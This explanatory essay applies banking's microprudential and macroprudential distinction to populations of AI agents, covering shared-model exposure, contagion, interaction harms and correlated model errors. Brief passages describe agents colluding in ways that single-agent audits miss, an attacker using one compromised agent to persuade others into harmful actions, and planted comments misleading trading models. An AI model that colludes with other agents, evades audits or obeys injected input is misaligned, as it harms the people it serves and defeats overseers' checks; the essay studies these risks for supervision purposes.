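# Microprudential and macroprudential risk in populations of AI agents: which harms belong to the system and who should supervise them

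## What do "microprudential" and "macroprudential" mean in banking?

Prudential supervision is the branch of financial regulation that tries to keep banks and similar firms from failing. Supervisors limit how much a bank may borrow, inspect its books and order changes when they find a weakness. Microprudential supervision deals with the soundness of each institution taken by itself, while macroprudential supervision deals with the failure of the financial system as a whole and the collective behaviour that produces it. Making individual banks sounder usually makes the system sounder too. But a step that protects one bank can harm others, and banks that each look sound on their own can put the system at risk if many of them have made the same bet.

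Regulators now face a similar problem with AI agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with limited human review. In the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the committee, which oversees the whole UK financial system, noted that it is hard to control both single agents and groups of agents working together. It added that common technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. Bank supervisors developed terms for this kind of problem a quarter of a century earlier.

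### Two aims and two pictures of risk

Much of that vocabulary goes back to Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, the Basel institution that serves the world's central banks. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000), a speech to bank supervisors, gives two deliberately simplified definitions that mark the ends of a spectrum. Real supervisors fall somewhere between them.

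A microprudential supervisor wants to limit the chance that any given institution fails, mainly to protect its depositors. A macroprudential supervisor wants to limit the cost to the economy when a large part of the financial system gets into trouble. Damage to the economy affects depositors even if they get all their money back. Crockett cited International Monetary Fund estimates that put the direct cost of banking crises above 10% of national income in more than a dozen cases over the previous 15 years.

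The two approaches also differ over where bad outcomes come from. The microprudential supervisor treats prices, defaults and the state of the economy as exogenous, meaning that institutions must prepare for them but do not cause them. The macroprudential supervisor sees institutions as partly causing these conditions. Their lending pushes up property prices and their selling pushes down share prices, and the results then hurt them. Economists call this kind of risk endogenous because it arises inside the system.

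Crockett thought the difference had much less to do with instruments. For example, a supervisor can require a bank to have more capital, the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. The aim may be to make that bank safer or to protect everyone else from its failure. The requirement looks the same in both cases, but the supervisor works out the amount differently.

Crockett compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities in which each security is an institution. The macroprudential supervisor looks at how the whole portfolio performs, while the microprudential supervisor gives each security equal and separate attention. Suppose that each of ten banks has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing this year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten have lent to the same property developers,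 and fail or survive together depending on how those developers do, the chance is one in a hundred. A supervisor who examines the banks one at a time finds the same one-in-a-hundred risk at each bank in both cases.

A microprudential standard sets the same target probability of insolvency for every bank, whereas a macroprudential standard is stricter for banks whose failure would do more damage. Comparing a bank with its peers is a natural check for a microprudential supervisor, but it can mislead a macroprudential one because it assumes that the average bank is behaving sensibly. Crockett pointed out that macroprudential standards could raise or lower the total capital in the system, depending on the size of the banks and how much they tend to get into trouble at the same time.

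### If every bank is sound, is the system sound?

Crockett summarized the microprudential view as "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound", and he had two objections to it.

One is that it aims for too much. The occasional failure of a single bank is not the problem, and a supervisor who tries to prevent every failure protects badly run banks from the consequences of their own decisions. Creditors who expect a rescue stop checking whom they lend to. Claudio Borio, an economist at the same institution, developed the point in a later essay, *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003). Even an economically unimportant failure can hurt a supervisor's reputation, so he expected a purely microprudential regime to drift towards overprotection, which he thought could itself cause instability.

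The other objection to the dictum is that pursuing each bank's soundness separately may not keep the system sound. It is a truism that if every bank stays sound, none has failed, but a bank's soundness depends partly on what other banks do, so how each bank pursues it matters. Crockett's example was lending in a recession. A single bank is wise to become choosier about borrowers, but if all banks do so, firms that needed credit fail and the loans already on the banks' books get worse. Assuming that what is safe for one bank is safe when every bank does it is a fallacy of composition. Crockett conceded that a supervisor would hardly tell an individual bank, for the sake of the system, not to tighten its standards.

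Borio summarized both objections by saying that the soundness of each institution is neither necessary nor sufficient for the soundness of the system. His comparison of the two approaches, slightly simplified, follows.

| | Macroprudential | Microprudential |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Limit distress across the system, to avoid losses of national output | Limit distress at individual institutions, to protect depositors and investors |
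| Model of risk | Partly endogenous: the system's own behaviour produces it | Exogenous: it comes from outside |
| Correlations and common exposures | Important | Irrelevant |
| Calibration of controls | Top-down, from the risk of system-wide distress | Bottom-up, from the risk of each institution |

The last row describes two procedures. In the top-down procedure, the supervisor decides how large a loss across the whole system is tolerable, estimates how much each institution adds to the risk of exceeding it, and sets each institution's requirements to match. In the bottom-up procedure, the supervisor sets requirements according to each institution's own risk, and the system's risk is whatever those individual risks add up to. The top-down procedure is more logical but much harder to carry out. Borio admitted that researchers had not yet settled how to split a bank's risk into a common part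 and a part of its own. He thought size was the only contributing factor that was fairly easy to measure.

### The cross-section and time

Borio divided system-wide risk along two dimensions. The cross-sectional dimension is the state of the system at one moment: which institutions hold the same assets, which owe money to which, and which are so large that their failure would disrupt the system. The time dimension is how risk builds up and unwinds over the years.

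In the cross-section, Borio argued that crises are far more serious when many institutions have the same exposure to the wider economy, and suffer together when it weakens, than when one bank's failure spreads to others. He thought his colleagues were wrong to focus on the second kind, in which a bank fails through bad management or fraud and its unpaid debts bring down the next. He accepted that this can happen, and named Herstatt (a German bank that failed in 1974) and Barings among possible examples. His evidence was mostly historical, drawn from the banking crises of Latin America, the Nordic countries, East Asia and Japan, together with one study of Austrian banks, and was not a controlled test. Still, his argument separates two causes of failure that are easy to confuse, since banks with the same bad loans can fail in the same week without owing one another anything.

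The time dimension concerns procyclicality, which is behaviour that enlarges an upswing or downswing already under way. In a boom, asset prices rise, borrowers look safe and banks lend more, which pushes prices up further. Crockett and Borio both noticed that the usual indicators of risk tend to be lowest near the peak, when hindsight shows the danger was greatest. They preferred to think of risk as growing during the boom and materialising in the recession, so banks should build up their defences in good years and draw on them in bad ones. This is the idea behind the extra layer of capital, now 2% of risk-weighted assets, that the Bank of England can release in a downturn.

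Borio argued that banks don't hold back during a boom unprompted because of their managers' incentives. A manager who holds back is certain to lose market share and has only a distant hope of winning it back in a slump that may not come, so even a sensible manager may not hold back.

### A fire sale in numbers

Banks fall into the same trap when they sell assets in a hurry. Crockett and Borio both described this in words, and an invented example shows the arithmetic.

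Five identical banks each want capital equal to at least 10% of their assets. After a round of bad loans, each holds 100 bonds worth $1 million apiece and owes $92 million. Its capital is the difference, $8 million, which is 8% of its assets. The textbook remedy is to sell assets and repay debt. If a bank sells 20 bonds at $1 million each and repays $20 million of debt, it has $80 million of assets, $72 million of debt and the same $8 million of capital, which is now 10% of its assets.

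That calculation holds the price fixed. Suppose instead that every 20 bonds sold push the price down by 0.6%, and that sellers receive the lower price. When all five banks sell 20 bonds each, the price falls by 3%. Each bank raises only $19.4 million, so it still owes $72.6 million. Its remaining 80 bonds are worth $77.6 million. Its capital falls to $5 million and its capital ratio to 6.4%, well below the ratio before the banks took this prudent step.

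The individual bank cannot escape by refusing to join in, as its ratio under four combinations of choices makes clear:

| | The other four hold | The other four sell |
|---|---|---|
| This bank holds | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| This bank sells | 9.3% | 6.4% |

Whatever the others do, each bank gets a better capital ratio by selling than by holding, but all five would be better off if they all held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gets worse if it repeats. A bank with $5 million of capital that still wants a 10% ratio must cut its assets to $50 million, so its next planned sale is $27.6 million, larger than the first.

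A supervisor visiting each bank would find a ratio below target and a management team taking the recommended steps. The supervisor would not see how much the other four banks are about to sell or how many buyers there are. The result depends on the assumed fall in price. If the market could absorb 100 bonds with a price fall of less than about 1.7%, every bank would improve its ratio, though it would end with somewhat less capital.

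### South Korea's leveraged funds

A similar mechanism appeared recently in South Korea's stock market. An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, is a pool of assets whose units trade like shares. A leveraged ETF promises a multiple of an asset's daily return, most often double. To deliver it, the manager has to adjust the fund's holdings at the end of each day, which is called rebalancing. AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, gives the example of a fund with $100 of investors' money and $200 of exposure to a share. If the share falls by 1%, the exposure shrinks to $198 and the investors' money to $98. Double $98 is $196, so the manager must sell $2. After a 1% rise, the manager must buy $2.

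A fund with net assets A that promises L times the daily return must trade L(L − 1) × r × A after a price change of r. A triple fund would therefore sell $6 where the double fund sells $2. Inverse funds, which gain when a share falls, must also sell after a fall, because L(L − 1) is still positive when L is negative.

On 27 May 2026, 14 leveraged funds on two companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, began trading in Seoul, along with two inverse funds. According to AMRO, trading in the funds reached about 40% of turnover on the KOSPI, the main Korean share index, on peak days, although their assets were less than 1% of the two companies' market value. The index had peaked at about 9,000, but by 30 July it had fallen to 5,594, according to *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (Lee, 2026).

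Sources disagree about how much of that fall the funds caused. Eric Balchunas, a Bloomberg ETF analyst whom Lee quoted, saw them as one channel for a worldwide rush into memory-chip shares, not the root cause of the boom or the bust. AMRO called the evidence mixed, partly because investors in such funds often buy after a fall, which offsets some of the managers' selling. *반도체주 쏠림에 주가 변동성 ↑* (홍, 2026), a Korean news report, summarises a September analysis in which the Bank of Korea blamed the funds for part of the volatility but also listed the market's dependence on a few chip makers, heavy foreign selling and record borrowing by individual investors. *The Bank of Korea Says "Leverage ETFs Increased Stock Index Volatility"* (Kim, 2020) describes an earlier study in which the bank found that index volatility rose as the market for leveraged index funds grew. The Bank of England concluded in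 November 2026 that the episode is evidence that procyclical rebalancing can amplify falls in share prices, but that the spillovers to other markets were limited. So the funds probably enlarged a fall that other forces began, and the wider financial system held up.

Rebalancing can do this without any fund malfunctioning. A manager who sells as the market falls is doing what the fund promised its investors, so checking each fund against its prospectus would reveal nothing wrong.

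The official response also shows why Crockett put so little weight on instruments, since each rule adopted or proposed applies to single funds, and some of them serve a system-wide purpose. Korean regulators stopped new listings, banned marketing and raised the minimum deposit, which mainly reduces demand from individual investors. AMRO suggested also reducing the collective effect by spreading the rebalancing trades over a longer period. Lee reported that the government wanted the power to cut the funds' leverage from two times to 1.5 or even one when markets became unstable. By the formula above, a cut to 1.5 would reduce the sale after a 1% fall from $2 to 75 cents per $100 of net assets. But the cut itself would force each fund to sell $50 of exposure per $100 of net assets, so a regulator who waited for a crash to impose it would add to the selling.

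### From banks to AI agents

Applying this distinction to AI requires three terms. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as sending messages, making payments or running code, with limited human review. An *agent population* is a set of many AI agents, usually controlled by different firms or people, that share models, tools or an environment, or that affect one another. A *foundation model* is a general AI model on which developers build many separate agents. Two companies may therefore run agents with different names, instructions and customers on the same foundation model, much as two banks with different branches may hold the same bonds. Separate experiments test whether AI agents that trade also herd as investors do.

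*Systematic* risk is risk that the members of a group share, so it does not average out as the group grows. Its opposite is idiosyncratic risk, which is specific to one member. *Systemic* risk, a similar term with a different meaning, is risk to the system as a whole.

A standard formula makes "does not average out" exact. Let each of n agents make errors whose size has variance σ², and let the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

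σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the agents' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), a hundred agents reduce the variance to a hundredth of σ². With a correlation of 0.3, they reduce it only to 0.307σ², and even ten thousand agents would reduce it only to about 0.300σ², because the systematic part of the variance remains however many agents there are.

A risk can be systematic without being systemic, or the reverse, though even specialists blur the two words. Borio, for example, at one point glosses "systematic" as "system-wide". If a thousand purchasing agents run on the same foundation model and all round invoices up by a cent, the error is systematic but doesn't endanger the economy. If one agent runs the hub through which a country's banks settle their payments, a fault unique to that agent could stop all of those payments, so the risk is systemic even though its origin is idiosyncratic.

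## What makes a harm belong to a population of AI agents rather than to one agent?

A harm belongs to a population of AI agents if someone who knew exactly how each agent behaves on its own would still misjudge how likely the harm is or how large it could become. This can happen because the agents share a flaw, pass faults to one another, or respond to one another in ways that do damage even though none of them is malfunctioning. These three kinds of harm and the ordinary failure of a single agent make up four classes. The classes combine distinctions from the published literature, and no taxonomy discussed below has exactly the same four.

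In an invented example, a hundred shops buy from one wholesaler, and each shop has an AI agent that normally orders one crate of stock a day.

*Single-system failure* is harm that one agent would cause even if it ran alone on the same inputs. For example, one shop's agent might misread the price list and order fifty crates. The shop would have the same problem if the other 99 agents did not exist.

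*Common exposure* is a shared model, tool, data source or provider that can make many agents fail together, whether or not they interact. For example, if a hundred agents run on the same foundation model, an update could make them all misread a price list on the same morning, even if they have never exchanged a message.

*Contagion* is the spread of a fault from one agent to others through links between them. For example, one agent misreads the list and posts the wrong figure in a channel the others check for tips, and they copy it.

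*Interaction harm* comes from how agents respond to one another, even though none of them malfunctions. For example, a wholesaler announces a delay, each agent sensibly orders an extra crate as a precaution, and the extra orders make the delay worse.

### One hundred agents, each failing on 1% of days

Suppose each agent places a mistaken order on 1% of days, and the wholesaler's staff can correct nine mistaken orders a day. If there are ten or more in a day, the staff can't correct them all, and deliveries to all the shops stop.

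If the agents fail independently, the chance of ten or more failures in a day is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k), summed from k = 10 to 100,

which is about 0.000000076, or one in 13 million. Deliveries would stop about once in 36,000 years. If the failures are fully correlated, all hundred agents fail together on 1% of days, so deliveries stop three or four times a year. The average is one failure a day in both cases, and, as with Crockett's banks, inspecting the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference. The correlation need not be complete to matter. If a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each agent's failures, it still strikes on one day in a thousand, which stops deliveries roughly every three years.

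For contagion, suppose the agents work in ten groups of ten, and a fault in any agent spreads to its whole group within the day but no further. To keep the comparison fair, suppose each agent develops its own faults on only about one day in a thousand, so that it still fails on 1% of days when faults spread from other agents are included. Each group then fails on 1% of days, and the chance that at least one group fails on a given day is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Deliveries stop roughly every ten days. That is far more often than under full correlation, but usually only ten agents fail, not a hundred. Which case is worse depends on how much the damage grows after the staff can no longer cope.

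The failure counts would be the same if the groups had no message channels but each used a different foundation model with its own occasional flaw. We therefore cannot distinguish contagion from common exposure by counting failures. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a mathematical study, US Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach the same conclusion about aggregate data in general. They add that agents' responses to one another can produce the same patterns in the data.

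The interaction case does not depend on the 1% failure rate. Suppose that each of the hundred shops normally orders one crate a day, the wholesaler can ship 120, and every shop has told its agent to double its order whenever the wholesaler announces a delay. A lorry is late, and the wholesaler announces a delay. If one agent doubled its order, the total would be 101 crates, which the wholesaler could ship. But all hundred agents double their orders, and the total is 200. The wholesaler fills orders as they arrive, so the first 60 shops get two crates each and the other 40 get none, although there was enough for every shop to have one. The wholesaler then announces another delay, and the agents double their orders again. If only 20 agents had the doubling rule, orders would total 120 and the delay would clear, but with 21 or more, orders would exceed what the wholesaler can ship and the delays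 would continue.

### Four tests

Four counterfactual tests, about what would have happened if one thing had been different, tell the classes apart.

The isolation test is whether an agent would still do harm if it ran alone on the same inputs from outside the population. Inputs from peers must be excluded. If an investigator replays a wrong tip that the agent copied from a peer, the agent will place the wrong order alone too, and contagion will look like a string of unrelated failures. If the agent does harm alone on outside inputs, the cause could be single-system failure or common exposure, since a shared flawed update would mislead each agent even if it had no peers.

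The independence test is whether the large loss would vanish if the agents failed independently, each at the same rate as before. A loss from common exposure practically would, because the chance of ten or more failures drops from 1% to one in 13 million. A loss from contagion would too. Independence would make no difference to the shop with fifty unwanted crates, or to the 40 empty shops, where no agent failed.

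The link test is whether the loss would disappear if someone cut the links between agents. A link is any way that one agent's behaviour changes what happens to another, even if they exchange no messages. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer research organisation in Germany, distinguishes direct interaction, such as communication, from indirect interaction, in which agents react to changes in their environment. Banks in a fire sale interact indirectly through the price of bonds, and the ordering agents do so through the queue for crates. The wholesaler could cut that link by reserving a share of the stock for each shop. A shared model is not a link if it influences the agents but they do not influence it.

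The repair test is whether repairing one faulty agent would prevent the loss. It would in a single-system failure, and it would in contagion if the repair came before the fault spread. It would not in common exposure, because 99 other agents would still have the flaw. In interaction harm, no agent is faulty, and removing the doubling rule from one agent would still leave orders for 199 crates.

| | Single-system failure | Common exposure | Contagion | Interaction harm |
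|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: does an agent do harm when it runs alone? | Yes | Yes | Only the agent where the fault began | No |
| Independence: does the loss vanish if failures become independent? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links: does the loss vanish without links between agents? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repair: does the loss vanish after the repair of one faulty agent? | Yes | No | Yes, if early enough | No |

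The independence and link tests together separate all four classes, so an investigator can use the other two tests as checks. Researchers can't rerun a real crisis with one condition changed, but they can rerun a simulated one. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) argues that sorting harms into types does not reveal what causes them. It proposes producing a harm in a simulated population, then changing one condition at a time: which agents can see each other's output, which acts first, how much they remember, or how alike they are. If the harm disappears when a condition changes, that condition is probably part of the cause.

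### Why common exposure counts

A supervisor who examines agents one at a time can miss harm from common exposure, contagion or interaction. Common exposure involves no influence of one agent on another, so macroprudential harm is a wider category than harm caused by interaction. Borio made a similar argument about banks, since he thought that shared exposures caused worse crises than the spread of failure from bank to bank. Nagaraj and Lee apply the point to AI agents. In their view, financial stability supervisors should limit shared exposures that do not average out, rather than prevent each individual failure.

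The difference affects both what a supervisor looks for and which remedies work. If a hundred agents never communicate but all depend on the same model, a map of every message and payment between them would show nothing wrong. Cutting off the agents' messages would not protect them from a bad model update, and moving them to different models would not shorten the queue for crates if they kept the doubling rule.

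A flaw in a shared model can create a risk that belongs to the population, even though it is a defect in one product and the developer is best placed to fix it. The damage depends on how many agents use the model, what they do with it and whether their owners can switch to another, and testing the model won't reveal any of these. For example, a defect that is a nuisance when three shops use the model would stop all deliveries if a hundred did.

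However, not every common exposure is a macroprudential problem. Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, so if each mistaken order did the same damage regardless of how many there were, it wouldn't change the average damage either. In the example, simultaneous failures are worse than scattered ones because the staff can correct only nine a day. A supervisor has to look for shared models and also for limits such as a fixed number of human reviewers or a single backup provider.

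### Weak and strong emergence

Writers on multi-agent AI often call population-level harms "emergent", a word with two senses. In the weak sense, a group's property is emergent if no member has it alone but it follows from what the members do and how they affect one another, even if simulation is the only practical way to find it. In the strong sense, a property is emergent if nobody could derive it even from complete knowledge of the members and their relations. The shortage of crates is emergent only in the weak sense, because no agent has a rule to leave 40 shops empty, but anyone could predict the shortage with a few lines of arithmetic.

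Definitions of emergence in the literature can sound stronger than they are. Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that "cannot be deduced or explained from the behavior of the single components" but arises from their interaction. This is weak emergence, because someone who also knows how the components interact may well be able to explain the behaviour. They adopt a typology by Fromm, in which weak emergence requires feedback between the whole and its parts. It is stable if some of the feedback reinforces a change and some restrains it, and unstable if there is only one kind. The doubling rule is unstable because all its feedback is reinforcing, as delays increase orders and orders lengthen delays. Darius and colleagues set aside strong emergence, for which Fromm's examples are on the scale of life and culture, because they know of no multi-agent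 system that produces it.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish emergent behaviour from "mere accumulations", where the whole is just the sum of its parts. They are particularly interested in groups of agents that acquire abilities or goals of their own, as a termite colony builds a mound that no termite could build alone. They acknowledge that their discussion is speculative, since they knew of no example among advanced AI agents and no obviously risky one among simpler systems.

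A supervisor needs only the weak sense of emergence, because inspecting agents one at a time already misses weakly emergent harms. No stress test or simulation could predict a strongly emergent harm, since it would not follow from the agents and their relations. Common exposure is not emergent even in Fromm's weak sense, because a bad update can reach a hundred agents without any feedback between them. A supervisor whose mandate covers only "emergent" risks might therefore have no power to act on common exposure.

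### How published taxonomies divide the harms

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. They sort the remaining failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to do so. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between competitors in a market.

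When agents competently pursue their goals, all three are kinds of interaction harm. Contagion and common exposure appear in a separate list of seven risk factors, which puts both the spread of errors and the correlated failure of similar models under "network effects". Agents that share a model can fail together without being connected to one another. This is easy to forget when correlated failure is classed as a network effect, although the label makes sense if one pictures the shared model as a heavily connected point in the network.

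One of their experiments is a clear case of interaction harm. They further trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on how drivers make way for an emergency vehicle. One copy learned the American rule of moving right, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving left. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, leaving the emergency vehicle without a clear path. The experiment was small, but the problem does not depend on weak models, since even an excellent driver who cannot communicate may not know which way a stranger will turn. Differences between the agents caused the harm, so making agents more diverse, the usual remedy for common exposure, could make this kind of harm worse. Switching either model to the other's rule would have cleared the road, even though each was right by its own rule, so the repair test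 must cover only the repair of a fault, not every change that helps.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines the Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon as the boundary beyond which the collective behaviour of interacting models becomes unstable, even if each model still behaves as intended individually. Its location depends on how densely the agents are connected, how hard their reasoning is to follow and how far their goals have drifted apart. In the wholesaler example, the boundary lies at 20 agents with the doubling rule. The paper also claims that correcting individual agents or individual connections does not restore balance past the horizon, which is a stronger claim than the example supports. The paper is conceptual and proposes measures, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents, but reports no measurements.

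Bisconti and colleagues define an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that arises from interaction, that evaluators cannot observe by testing a single model, and that makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. Common exposure to a flaw in a shared model does not fit this definition, because it needs no interaction and a test of the model may well reveal the flaw. The paper's list of risks is broader than its definition. It includes "false consensus", in which agents agree too soon because they have similar designs, prompts or training, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which evaluators can find in a model running alone.

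Pierucci and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later moved sycophancy to a separate single-agent level. Their other levels are local exchanges (micro), groups (meso) and whole populations (macro), and they attribute the risks at all of these to interaction. The scheme has no place for large-scale harm that arises without interaction, such as harm from a hundred unconnected agents with the same flaw. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a related paper from the laboratory, uses the term "agentic alignment drift" for one kind of interaction harm, in which agents that each behave well alone come to collude in ways that audits of single agents miss.

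Darius and colleagues define systemic risk by the size of the damage, which must seriously impair a system that combines people and technology or seriously harm social values, assets or goods. That definition would allow for common exposure, but they chose to study only risks that emerge from interaction. They identify 17 of these in seven categories. They attribute one, "strong coupling", mainly to agents' trust in one another rather than to agents independently reaching the same decision, which is the distinction between contagion and common exposure. Another, "lack of system-level safety", covers every bad outcome in a system made of safe agents, so it overlaps with most of the others.

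Nagaraj and Lee's scheme is the closest match to the four classes. They list single-agent risk, monoculture (their term for dependence on a shared model), contagion and interaction. They also list irreversibility, but this describes whether anyone can undo the damage rather than where it came from, and it can apply to a harm of any class.

### Mixed cases

A harm can have several of these causes at once. Suppose that a flaw in a shared model makes 20 of the hundred agents fail, and that each passes its fault to an average of 1.5 others, so that 50 fail in all. Cutting the links would prevent 30 of these failures. Making the original failures independent would prevent 47 or 48, because typically only one agent would fail at first and it would cause one or two more failures. These numbers add up to far more than 50 because each cause multiplies the effect of the other, so assigning a percentage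 of the failures to each cause makes no sense. A supervisor can still ask how many failures each remedy would prevent and what it would cost.

Nagaraj and Lee analyse two ways in which interaction and common exposure combine. In the first, agents respond both to a shared shock and to one another. If each agent takes on half of the average harm among its peers, the shock does twice as much damage as it would if they ignored one another. In the second, the agents share no model but defer to one another more when conditions are bad. Their deference rises at the same time, so their losses rise together, and using a different model for each agent does not help. Rules that keep agents from becoming more deferential under stress would help, as would dividing the population into groups that face separate conditions. This second mechanism rests on an untested assumption, and Nagaraj and Lee call it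 a conjecture.

An attacker who controls one agent may use it to persuade other agents to take a harmful action, which they carry out with their own legitimate permissions. This is contagion by the repair test, because repairing the first agent in time would have prevented all of the harm. It resembles interaction harm, however, in that nothing in the persuaded agents has broken. Separating the agents' passwords and tools will not stop it if the agents can still exchange messages.

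The answer can also depend on the period under study. Over a single day, a shared model is only a common exposure. Over a year, it can also link the agents if a developer retrains it on text they produce, which can spread one agent's errors to all the others.

The tests identify where a harm comes from, not how large it is. A fault in the agent that runs a country's payments hub is therefore a single-system failure, however many payments it stops. Crockett's case for stricter standards where a failure would do more damage still applies to such an agent.

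## Why does a shared model make many agents fail together?

A flaw in a foundation model reaches every agent built on it at about the same time, so their errors do not average out as those of unrelated agents do. When a bad model update makes agents overpay, none underpays to offset the error, and adding agents on the same model only adds overpayments. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike similarly crashed Windows computers that received it, without any computer infecting another.

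### The average loss on the worst days

*Expected shortfall* is the mean loss in the worst cases. At the 95% level, for example, it is the mean loss on the worst 5% of days. The level is usually written τ, so the worst days make up a share 1 − τ of all days.

Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall to show what a shared shock does to a growing population. In their model, each agent's loss has two parts. One part is the agent's own, independent of the other agents' losses, and averages μ. The other is a shock of size M that hits all the agents at once with probability p. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent tends to

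Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

while the expected loss is only Mp + μ.

Suppose the shock costs each agent $100 and occurs on 1% of days, and the agents' own errors cost an average of $1 per agent each day. The expected loss is then $2 per agent a day. The expected shortfall at the 95% level, which is the average loss over the worst 5% of days, is $21 per agent. In a typical run of 100 days, the worst five are one shock day with a loss of $101 and four ordinary days with losses of $1 each, for an average of $21.

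The next table shows how quickly the expected shortfall approaches its limit if each agent's own errors cost it $100 on 1% of days, independently of the other agents.

| Number of agents | Expected shortfall without a shared shock | With a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| 100 | $3.40 | $23.00 |
| 10,000 | $1.20 | $21.20 |
| Limit | $1.00 | $21.00 |

Growth removes nearly all of the risk from the agents' own errors and none of the risk from the shock.

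The formula holds only if p is no larger than 1 − τ, which here means the shock strikes on at most 5% of days. If it strikes more often, the worst 5% of days are all shock days, and the expected shortfall stays at $101. For the same shock, raising the level to 99% also brings the expected shortfall to $101, because the worst 1% of days are all shock days.

The theorem assumes that the shared shock exists and shows what would follow from it, so it is not evidence that real models suffer such shocks. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameters illustrative and regard estimating realistic ones as the main open problem.

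### What independent models would change

Suppose the agents' owners split them equally between two models that fail independently, each on 1% of days. A shock now hits half the agents, so the average loss on a shock day is usually $51, but shock days are almost twice as common. The expected shortfall at the 95% level stays at $21 because all the shock days still fit within the worst 5%. At the 99% level it falls by about half. Ten independent models would reduce the 95% figure to about $12, and a hundred to about $4.40. A supervisor therefore has to look at the rarest and worst days to see whether a second provider helps.

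These benefits depend on the models failing independently. The opposite condition, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, is called *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farms that all plant a single variety of a crop and can lose it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) formalizes the idea and proves that a group can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better on its own than any alternative, because everyone then makes the same errors. For example, two employers who rank applicants with the same program will overlook the same good applicant, but if they used separate programs, one might hire the person the other missed.

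### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

If models from different companies make the same mistakes, a population can be a monoculture even though its agents run on many models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 349 models answered about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and how 71 models answered about 14,000 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

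Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two strangers would choose the same ones fairly often. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline, estimated from how often other models choose the same wrong answer. To test whether unrelated text could predict shared failures, they gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a compression program could shorten two models' responses together than separately. Pairs whose responses had less structure in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The association was modest, averaging −0.22 on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

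Some of the most striking correlations in the literature should be discounted. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. But part of that correlation comes from measuring the errors against the same yes-or-no outcomes. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer "about 50%" will both be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors will correlate almost perfectly.

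A shared leaning can have a similar effect. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. When all three models called the same stock in a calm market, they unanimously recommended buying it 97% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, largely because models that all recommend buying are right or wrong together. This is one investor's record over nine months, and it is better evidence of shared optimism than of shared misjudgements of particular companies. But shared optimism is enough to send many orders in a market the same way.

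A simple formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent models. If n models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgement is worth about

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Zhang's three models are worth 1.03. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models sorting software packages had a correlation of about 0.52 and were worth 1.6. However many models one adds, the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 an unlimited supply of models is worth only two.

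### Agreement on good and bad information

Agents that act alike do no harm if they are all correct. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remainder reflected other influences, such as price trends and analysts' opinions. Across the 21 pairs of models, the correlation between these remainders rose with the models' scores on general tests of ability. Averaging over ever more models would cut the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to about 0.010, so by the formula above no panel of these models would be worth much more than two independent ones. The evidence is thinner than the number of pairs suggests, however, because there are only seven models and each belongs to six of the pairs.

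Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one stock. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the models' share of trading grew. They call the result mixed because peak instability also rose.

In a further experiment, every agent received eight comments in each round that said the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told it to trade on a lower estimate. The gap between the price and the true value grew as more models joined. With only models trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

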